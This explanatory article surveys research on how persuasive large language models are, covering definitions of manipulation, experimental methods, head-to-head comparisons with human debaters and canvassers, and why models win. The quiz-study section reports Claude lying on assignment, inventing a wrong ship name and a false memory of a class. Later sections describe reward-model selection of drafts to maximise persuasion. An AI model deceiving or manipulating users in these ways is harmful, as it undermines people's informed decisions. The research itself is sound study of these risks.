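# Large language models as argument generators: persuasiveness, cognitive biases and the risks of machine rhetoric

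## What counts as persuasion and how it is measured

Persuasion by large language models is the use of text-generating AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, which includes arguments for almost every position people have defended. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

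Little in that process ties a model to one side of an ordinary dispute. A user can ask for the case for a higher minimum wage and then the case against it, and both will be fluent. Some models decline some requests, but on most political and commercial questions the instruction determines which side the model argues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigning models a stance in advance on issues drawn from a list of 707 in British politics. Print, broadcasting and targeted online advertising distributed messages that people had written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) describes how machines now write the messages too, and can write a different one for each reader.

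### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Scholars have not agreed on what counts as persuasion. Some include every form of influence, even threats, while others include only appeals to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) takes a middle position, defining persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that they could, at least in theory, resist. This covers both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. The definition excludes coercion, which works through incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as a threat of violence.

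Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme and add a test. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation avoids that scrutiny. They also separate manipulation from nudging, which rearranges the options a person sees.

Suppose a shopper asks an online store's chat assistant whether to buy a £400 tumble dryer or a £650 one, and the store has instructed the assistant to sell the more expensive model. The assistant could explain that this model uses about half the electricity, which saves someone who dries four loads a week roughly £90 a year and recovers the extra £250 in just under three years. It could add that the model is poor value for someone who dries one load a week. The shopper can check each step and decide not to buy. If the assistant instead claimed that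 only two machines remained at this price when the warehouse was full, that would be deception. It could also tell a true, distressing story about a family whose cheap dryer caught fire without mentioning how rarely that happens, or remark that a parent who cared about the planet would not hesitate. Both are manipulation, though neither requires a false statement. Placing the more expensive dryer in the shopper's basket by default would be a nudge. Threatening to cancel the guarantee on her fridge unless she bought it would be attempted coercion.

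The goal and the sale are the same in every case, which is why El-Sayed and his co-authors insist on looking at the process of persuasion as well as its outcome. On their account, manipulation does some wrong even when the shopper ends up with the better dryer, because it fails to respect her capacity to decide. Rational persuasion can still end badly. In their example, someone is persuaded with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

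In practice, the categories overlap. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise while shaming a client about his body. Whether manipulation must be covert, as many definitions assume, is also disputed. The overlap matters more for measurement, because if a survey records only a person's final opinion, researchers cannot tell which part of the conversation changed it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count a model's manipulative techniques separately from the changes in belief and behaviour that follow.

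### Mental shortcuts and the two routes

The classic account of cognitive bias is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People rarely calculate probabilities and instead rely on heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard question with an easier one. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. The rule usually works because distant objects do look less sharp, but in poor visibility it makes things seem farther away than they are. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of this kind, produced by a shortcut that usually works well.

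One such shortcut is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For a while after passing an overturned car, a driver will think accidents are more likely, though the road is no more dangerous than before. The story of the burning dryer works the same way.

Authority bias gives a claim extra weight because of who makes it. Quoting an expert is not in itself a trick. In their scheme for marking bias triggers in news articles, Fettach and De Bie (2026, *BAIT*) distinguish credentials that accompany evidence from credentials that replace it. "A leading engineer recommends this dryer" gives a shopper only the credential, whereas the engineer's meter readings from fifty loads in each dryer tested would give her evidence to examine.

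Confirmation bias is harder to identify in a text. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, usually without noticing. An attorney builds a one-sided case deliberately, whereas someone with confirmation bias thinks he is weighing the evidence. A language model instructed to persuade resembles the attorney, at least in its output. Fettach and De Bie exclude confirmation bias from their scheme because it depends on prior belief, so the same paragraph will confirm one reader's views and irritate another. To exploit the bias, a persuader has to know or guess what the listener already thinks.

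*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) argues that the effect of these shortcuts depends on "elaboration", or how carefully the listener thinks about the arguments in a message. When people have both the motivation and the ability to think carefully, persuasion takes the "central route" and depends on the quality of the arguments. When they lack either, it takes the "peripheral route" and depends on simple cues, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. For example, one citizen might judge a tax reform proposal by recalculating her own taxes under the new rules, while another might back it because he trusts the Treasury secretary. These routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people fall somewhere between them.

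*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes an early experiment designed to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of their source. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half believed that the change might come the following year, and half that it was ten years off. Some heard strong arguments and some weak ones. Some believed that the report came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others that a high-school class had written it. The theory predicts that students who might have to take the exam will respond mainly to the arguments, and the others mainly to the source.

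Both versions of the recording deliberately contained eight arguments. An earlier experiment by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken had varied the number of arguments, and Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that there are many reasons without weighing any of them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) discuss the same rule of thumb, that long messages are strong ones, in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. The objection also applies to language models, which can fill a screen with facts in seconds. If a reply like this changes a reader's mind, she may have considered the facts or only been impressed by how many there were.

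Whether persuasion takes the central or the peripheral route does not determine whether it is rational or manipulative. Taking a competent doctor's word is peripheral and often sensible. Someone who thinks hard about invented statistics is using the central route but is still being deceived.

The model also predicts that attitudes people reach by the central route will last longer, guide behaviour better and stand up better to later counterarguments. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* summarises the two main criticisms: the theory is flexible enough to be hard to refute, and a rival "unimodel" explains the same findings with one process that handles both easy and hard information. Even Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue for the single process, credit the two-route models with explaining why an expert source helps in some circumstances and not in others. For the study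 of machine persuasion, the model is probably best treated as a guide to what to look for.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on the persuasiveness of language models share one design. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, typically from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group or a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits the researchers did not measure, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment. The treatment group then reads a persuasive message or talks with a persuader; in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted two to ten turns. Finally, everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups.

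Say the treatment group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50. The persuasive effect is

58 − 50 = 8 percentage points.

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the effect in standard deviation units is

8 ÷ 25 = 0.32.

The second figure, 0.32, allows comparison across scales. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of the same relative size would be about half a point. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.32 means that the average treated person ends up more favourable than about 63% of the control group. An average shift of 8 points could come from everyone moving 8 points, or from one person in five moving 40 and the rest not moving, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

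Larger samples give more reliable estimates. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way with 500 people in each group, but nearly 10 with 50, which would make the result compatible with no effect. Researchers can reduce the margin by adjusting statistically for each person's first rating, which predicts much of the second. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, this adjustment shrinks the margin by 40%.

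A before-and-after comparison without a control group would be much weaker evidence of persuasion than one with a control group, because people shift their answers when asked twice, and some try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Petty and colleagues dealt with the second problem by telling students that they were rating tapes for broadcast quality.

The choice of control group changes what the effect means. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic such as recycling, which cancels out any effect of chatting itself. Akbulut and colleagues gave control participants cards with one-sided information. This comparison measures only how much more persuasive the model is than the cards, so the effect should look smaller than if control participants had received no information.

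When a model argues for a claim with some participants and against it with others, their changes in opinion would cancel out in a plain average. Researchers therefore score answers so that higher scores mean closer agreement with the side the model argued. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for example, a final answer of 30 counts as 70 if the model argued against the claim.

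These choices let researchers pick the analysis that gives the most striking answer. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding even if the treatment does nothing. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a public, dated plan of their outcomes and tests before seeing the data. Studies rarely follow their plans exactly, and a good paper discloses the changes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) lists its departures from the plan, including a switch to a larger control group for its weekly surveys. It reports both the original comparison and the new one, and labels unplanned analyses as post hoc. Preregistration limits selective reporting, but it does not fix a poor measure or an unrealistic setting.

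### What the number leaves open

An 8-point effect can come from very different treatments. In a conversation, the persuader can answer a person's objections as they come up, which a one-off message written in advance can't do. Conversations also tend to last longer and contain more arguments, so when a conversation persuades more than a message, its responsiveness may not be the only reason.

A rating of someone's attitude does not show whether they will act on it. Petty and Cacioppo define an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and people often approve of causes for which they do nothing. Some experiments therefore measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* let participants sign real British petitions and make a choice about donating money. Such actions are harder to dismiss as polite agreement, though signing a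 petition online takes less commitment than voting or changing a medical treatment.

Most studies collect the second rating within minutes of the conversation. To find out how much of the effect lasts, researchers have to contact both groups again after weeks or months, because the control group's opinions will have changed too. If the gap between the groups was 8 points on the day and is 2 points a month later, a quarter of the effect remains. That figure also depends on who responds, and the effect will look more durable than it is if the participants who resented the conversation ignore the second invitation.

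## Language models against human persuaders

An 8-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve on the same topic with the same audience. Researchers have made that comparison since 2022, and over four years the result has gone from a rough tie to a clear lead for the models. The models improved, but the experiments also changed. Early ones compared single written messages, and the human writers were often amateurs. The most recent ones tested models in live conversations against champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

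### Written messages

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 4,829 Americans at the end of 2022. For the first of their three experiments, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in all public places. Fifty people who already leaned towards a ban wrote messages to the same instruction. They were recruited on Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay, and the writer of the most persuasive message would win $100. Participants then read one of these messages or, in the control group, a text on an unrelated subject such as the history of skiing.

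GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. In the second experiment, on banning assault weapons, the model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. The third experiment had no human writers, but the model's effect on support for four other policies, including a carbon tax, was similar, at 3.2 points. When Bai and colleagues asked readers who had probably written the text, 94% of those who had read an unselected model message chose some kind of human author.

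The researchers also tested a mixed arrangement, closer to how a campaign office might work, in which people read five machine-written messages and picked the one they thought would persuade best. The chosen messages did about one point better than the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* reports a similar near-tie between GPT-3 and human writers, though the human texts in this study were real propaganda. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim the propaganda promoted. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original articles and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions.

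The human benchmark in Bai and colleagues' experiments was modest. Fifty writers competed for one $100 prize, an average of $2 each, and they were recruited on Prolific, where few users write persuasion for a living. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, therefore recruited eight American political consultants, who wrote 18 messages in total. The model was GPT-4. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, gave their views on vaccine mandates, deportation and whether US elections are rigged. Each read one short message on each subject, except for a control group that read nothing.

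GPT-4 wrote some messages plainly and others as a partisan Democrat or Republican, on the theory that people listen to those who resemble them. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did about a point better than plain ones when they argued for a position and about a point worse when they argued against it, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly, since participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

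GPT-4's plain messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. All of that lead came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 4.1 points in arguing that elections are rigged, by 3.4 in arguing for deportation (statistically the weakest of these results) and by 6.3 in arguing against vaccine mandates. When they argued the opposite sides, the gap was never more than 1.5 points and could have been due to chance.

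All eight consultants were Democrats, because Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which suggests similar effort, but they may still have been worse at arguing for positions they disagreed with. The left-leaning half of the experiment is therefore the fairer comparison, and there GPT-4 tied with professionals arguing for their own side. Even that result probably understates what consultants can do, because they rarely work in messages of eight to twelve sentences and a real campaign may give a team weeks to develop its material.

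### Why the pooled estimate is close to zero

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, giving more weight to more precise studies. For *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched the literature up to May 2025, screened 112 papers and included the seven that compared models directly with people and had usable statistics. These seven had 17,422 participants in total and yielded 12 estimates, two of them from Bai and colleagues and one from the propaganda study.

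The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point, and the data are consistent with anything from about one point behind to two points ahead.

The 12 estimates varied widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues put the heterogeneity at 76%, meaning that about three-quarters of this variation was more than chance would produce, so the studies were evidently not all measuring the same gap. The researchers tested three possible explanations: which model the study used, whether it sent a single message or held a conversation, and whether the subject was politics, health or something else. None of these explained the variation on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis,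 models did 0.49 units worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, a very large difference by the standards of this research.

That figure is unreliable. The same calculation ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and it estimates six quantities from only 12 data points. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their calculation may be overfitted, meaning that it may reflect chance features of these studies and fail on new ones. Every GPT-3 estimate comes from single messages and every Claude estimate from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. There is therefore almost no way to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model or the subject.

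The human persuaders also varied between studies. Each estimate measures the gap in persuasiveness between a model and the people recruited for that study, so a more persuasive model can show a smaller lead if it is compared with more persuasive people.

An average near zero is nonetheless what one would expect if models had started behind and then moved ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven estimates from older message studies put the models 0.05 units behind, and five from newer conversation studies put them 0.12 ahead. The simple average is

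(7 × −0.05 + 5 × 0.12) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.02.

For the next conversational model, 0.12 is the relevant estimate, and the average would be misleading. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones favoured human persuaders, and the running estimate rose to about zero once they included those from 2024 and 2025. They suspect that the rise reflects the change from messages to conversations at least as much as better models. Bai and colleagues offer a little evidence for this. In November 2023, they gave GPT-4 the smoking prompt that GPT-3 had received a year earlier, and the two models wrote messages in very similar language, but they did not test the new messages on readers.

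### A quiz with prizes

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran one of the conversation studies in the meta-analysis. They recruited 1,242 Americans, 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers, and wanted both groups to have a reason to try. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a live chat, half with a human persuader and half with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

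For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the quiz taker did not know which. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help. The 50 most successful persuaders each won £10, twice the basic fee, and the most accurate quiz takers could win the same amount.

Human and AI persuaders lied fluently when the task required it. One question was about the ship Charles Darwin sailed on, the *Beagle*. A human persuader assigned to argue for a wrong answer told her partner it was the *Terrier*, named after the builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude, given the same assignment, said it was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

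Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader argued for in 67.5% of cases with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a gap of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). The rates were 88.6% with Claude and 85.1% with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and 45.7% and 35.4% when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

These percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so a better baseline is the quiz takers who worked alone, who got 70% of the questions right. Claude helped more than human persuaders when the advice was honest, raising accuracy to 82% compared with 78%, and did more harm when the advice was dishonest, lowering accuracy to 55% compared with 62%.

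Claude's lead over human persuaders was much firmer when it argued for wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 easiest questions, its advantage in arguing for right answers was no longer statistically significant, while its advantage in arguing for wrong ones stayed at about 10 points. Part of this asymmetry arises because, if most people already know the right answer, a persuader arguing for it has few left to convince.

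The lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change. Claude's decline was clear only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of the truth while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards (61% of the time, down from 73%). There was no such drop with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it fits the idea that people stop trusting an adviser they have caught being wrong. Because the lead shrank over the ten questions, a longer quiz might have shown a smaller average gap.

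A second experiment, using the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. DeepSeek had no clear lead over human persuaders overall or when arguing for right answers, though it was 6.5 points ahead when arguing for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomized.

It is unclear how hard the human persuaders tried. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, in chats that lasted at least two minutes. The subject matter also made persuasion easier than it often is, because few people have a personal stake in the name of Darwin's ship. Opinions about immigration or taxes are tied to people's loyalties, and people who change them can lose standing with their friends or group.

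### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put far more effort into finding and equipping the human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three concerned opinions on ten positions in British policy. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

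The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders competed against four kinds of human persuaders and were leading models of the period, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed every model to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in their earlier research on British political issues.

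| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific users | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors from world championship debating, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; £140 an hour and a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |

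Experts could win cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners on top of their hourly pay. The experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. The debaters practised with real participants for about an hour and a half in total, which got them used to the chat window and the kind of person they would meet there. They did not learn from these sessions how persuasive they had been, and tournament winners had learned only that they had reached the next round.

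All the human groups changed people's minds. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group, a little more than half the AI's effect in the same experiment. Across the first two experiments, the AI's effect was about 14 points. Skill evidently matters too, since the tournament winners were 2.6 points closer to the AI than people chosen at random. But the canvassers, even with the experience of 10,000 professional conversations, came no closer to the AI than amateurs who had won an online tournament.

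One likely reason is that canvassers normally work face to face, while these conversations were entirely in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or facial expressions. It is uncertain whether restoring these would close the 6-point gap. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding comes from comparing people with AI, and persuasion may work differently in a courtroom or a negotiation.

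The chat software may also have held people back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could pass off AI-written text as their own, and they stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. Both rules make the comparison cleaner, but a debater who had researched an issue for days could not paste in a prepared paragraph, as a campaigner answering messages at work surely would.

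The AI's advantage does not seem to depend on human persuaders competing with it on facts, of which it has more. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. They were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, and the AI's advantage over them was 6.0 points. This evidence is weaker than an experiment that assigned approaches, because the persuaders chose their own and reported them themselves.

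Group averages could still hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each lay persuader and debater. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. (Some people appear twice, because the total counts coached debaters separately.) Any single estimate is rough, since the elite debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each. The spread within the groups is more informative. After allowing for chance, the researchers found a typical standard deviation of only 0.7 points among persuaders in the same group, so a debater would have to be many standard deviations above the average to close a gap of more than 4 points. The pool of debaters was small, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, none of whom they tested, might do better.

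The audience was also narrow, consisting of paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to someone about politics. Many came back for several sessions, but the AI's lead held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so a few habitual survey takers are unlikely to have produced it. The result is weaker evidence about people who would leave such a conversation. Persuaders and participants were also strangers, whereas much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between patients and a doctor they have known for years. In those conversations, the human persuader starts with some trust, which the experiment deliberately removed. When the researchers surveyed participants again months later, the AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points.

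### Coaching the debaters

In the first experiment, the debaters lost to the AI without learning which of their arguments worked. To help them find out, Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool for the second experiment. Debaters could use it to practise against the same AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments in their conversations. Forty-three coached debaters then held 1,081 new conversations.

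The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points in their first experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the first three experiments.) Coaching may have helped, but some of the 1.9-point improvement could reflect a change in the participants or the models between the two experiments. After coaching, the debaters' average message grew only from 54 words to 59, and they took slightly longer to send each one. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited it to messages of human length.

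The result is strong evidence that a short course of feedback is not enough. It is weaker evidence about what people could learn with more time, because the debaters had trained for years in spoken debate before judges but had little practice in typed conversation with one undecided stranger. The coaching also taught them to beat the AI by using its own style of argument, and a programme built around people's strengths might have produced a different result.

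### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money, since changing a rating on a screen requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, again paid £140 an hour with prizes for the best, tried to persuade participants to donate to the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus they received from the study. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to follow a single strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, this kind of information had been effective in getting people to take political action.

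Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, or about 21p. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The difference of 14.7 points is very unlikely to be chance (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The canvassers' effect is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points, so the headline estimate that the AI was more than three times as effective is imprecise.

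The AI persuaded more people to donate, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave about 13p more. The larger gifts therefore explain more of its lead than the extra donors do. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are hard to interpret because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, people who have just been convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

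This is a better test of persuasion than an opinion scale, and the canvassers were working for a cause they knew well. The task still differed considerably from their ordinary job. The firm's figures for Save the Children work out to about £36.50 per donor, which people gave from their own money, whereas participants here were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them. The experiment did not measure large or regular donations, which may depend more on whether people trust whoever is asking.

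## Why the models persuade

The leading explanation of why language models persuade is that they can present far more claims than a person can in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. In the first of their 2026 experiments, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The best evidence for this explanation is that the coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages.

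### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to write at a debater's pace. The software held back each reply by a random delay averaging 92 seconds, and the prompt gave the models a target length. Models follow word limits only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little, so the researchers reset the target every day. If L is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next target was

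(L − p × M) ÷ (1 − p).

With a goal of 51 words per message, if the first 40% of the conversations averaged 60, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. By the end, the throttled AI averaged 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59.

Throttling reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). The estimated difference between the throttled AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). People kept the slower conversations going for about as many turns, 6.4 on average compared with 6.5 for the ordinary AI.

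Participants also rated their partners afterwards. When the AI was throttled, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much. One would expect this if throttling mainly reduced the information the AI gave, although waiting a minute and a half for each reply evidently made the chat less pleasant too.

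The throttle changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The answer would affect whether the result applies in other settings. In an email campaign, for example, nobody expects an instant reply, so an AI would keep its advantage in length but gain little from its speed.

The throughput explanation also fits earlier findings that models and people were about equally persuasive. Most of these findings came from single messages of similar length, where a model had no advantage in volume, although the models were also weaker then. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that Bai and colleagues' model was no more persuasive than people, even though its messages were more logical and factual.

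### Counting claims

Writing quickly would not help an AI much if it filled its messages with padding, so Hackenburg and colleagues looked at claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A claim is fact-checkable if someone could check it against evidence, whether it is true or false. "Signal faults caused most of last year's rail delays" is fact-checkable, unlike "we all deserve better trains".

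Throttling cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, a linear fit on the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average persuasive effects (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as good among the human groups alone. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the numbers of words and claims together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After they allowed for claims, the gap between AI and people was at most 1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

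The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Going from 12 claims to 37 is a little over a threefold increase, or 1.62 doublings, and it went with a gain of 4.2 points:

4.2 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 2.6 points per doubling.

This is an illustration based on two conditions, not Hackenburg and colleagues' own estimate. It does not prove that the missing claims caused the loss, because the throttled AI was also slower, briefer and less enjoyable to talk to.

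The debaters provide a partial check. Coaching increased the number of claims they made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, coaching should have made them 1.6 points more persuasive. The measured improvement was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is compatible with both the predicted improvement and no improvement.

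The same figures suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. The throttled AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than 5, yet they were equally persuasive. At 2.6 points per doubling, the throttled AI should have won by about 3.6 points, well outside the interval. Each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them to what their partner had just said. Models may also write poorly when they have to compress an argument into 50 words. Claim density may still account for most of the ordinary AI's lead over people.

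### Changing the instructions

Every AI persuader in the 2026 experiments on political opinions relied on information, so those experiments cannot show whether another approach would have done as well with fewer facts. Hackenburg and colleagues had tested this in their 2025 study of British politics. Its three experiments used 19 models and involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, bringing the total to 76,977 participations. In each conversation, the software randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, the most basic of which was to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows the results of the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

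| Instruction | What the model had to do | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to the basic instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Free choice | Use any mix of the strategies, or none | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical devices from British parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
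| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The information instruction was the most persuasive overall. Averaged over all three experiments, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its true strength is very uncertain.

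This is better evidence than a comparison between debaters and canvassers, because the instruction each participant's model received was assigned at random. Still, each instruction changed more than the number of claims. The norms instruction nearly tripled the number of claims compared with the basic one but made the model slightly less persuasive, so what the claims are about evidently matters too. For example, the claim that most people in Leeds support a new tram line can be checked, but it gives a listener much less reason to support the line than its cost or its effect on traffic would.

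Deep canvassing did poorly, although human canvassers have used it to change minds on doorsteps. Patient questions may be less effective when people know that the listener is a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly caution that they tested these strategies only as language models carried them out.

In the same study, conversations were more persuasive than fixed messages of 200 words. A message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points and the conversation added 2.9. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so some of the extra effect may come from the greater amount of text.

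### Training a model to persuade

The largest gain in the 2025 study, 51%, came from post-training designed to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods on two open models from Meta's Llama family. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate good examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

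The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how far the participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This process does not change the persuading model, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing among its drafts.

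Choosing drafts with the reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which may have been due to chance. The 51% figure comes from the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With the reward model, its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, roughly level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous August. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many models of this kind are small enough to run on a laptop.

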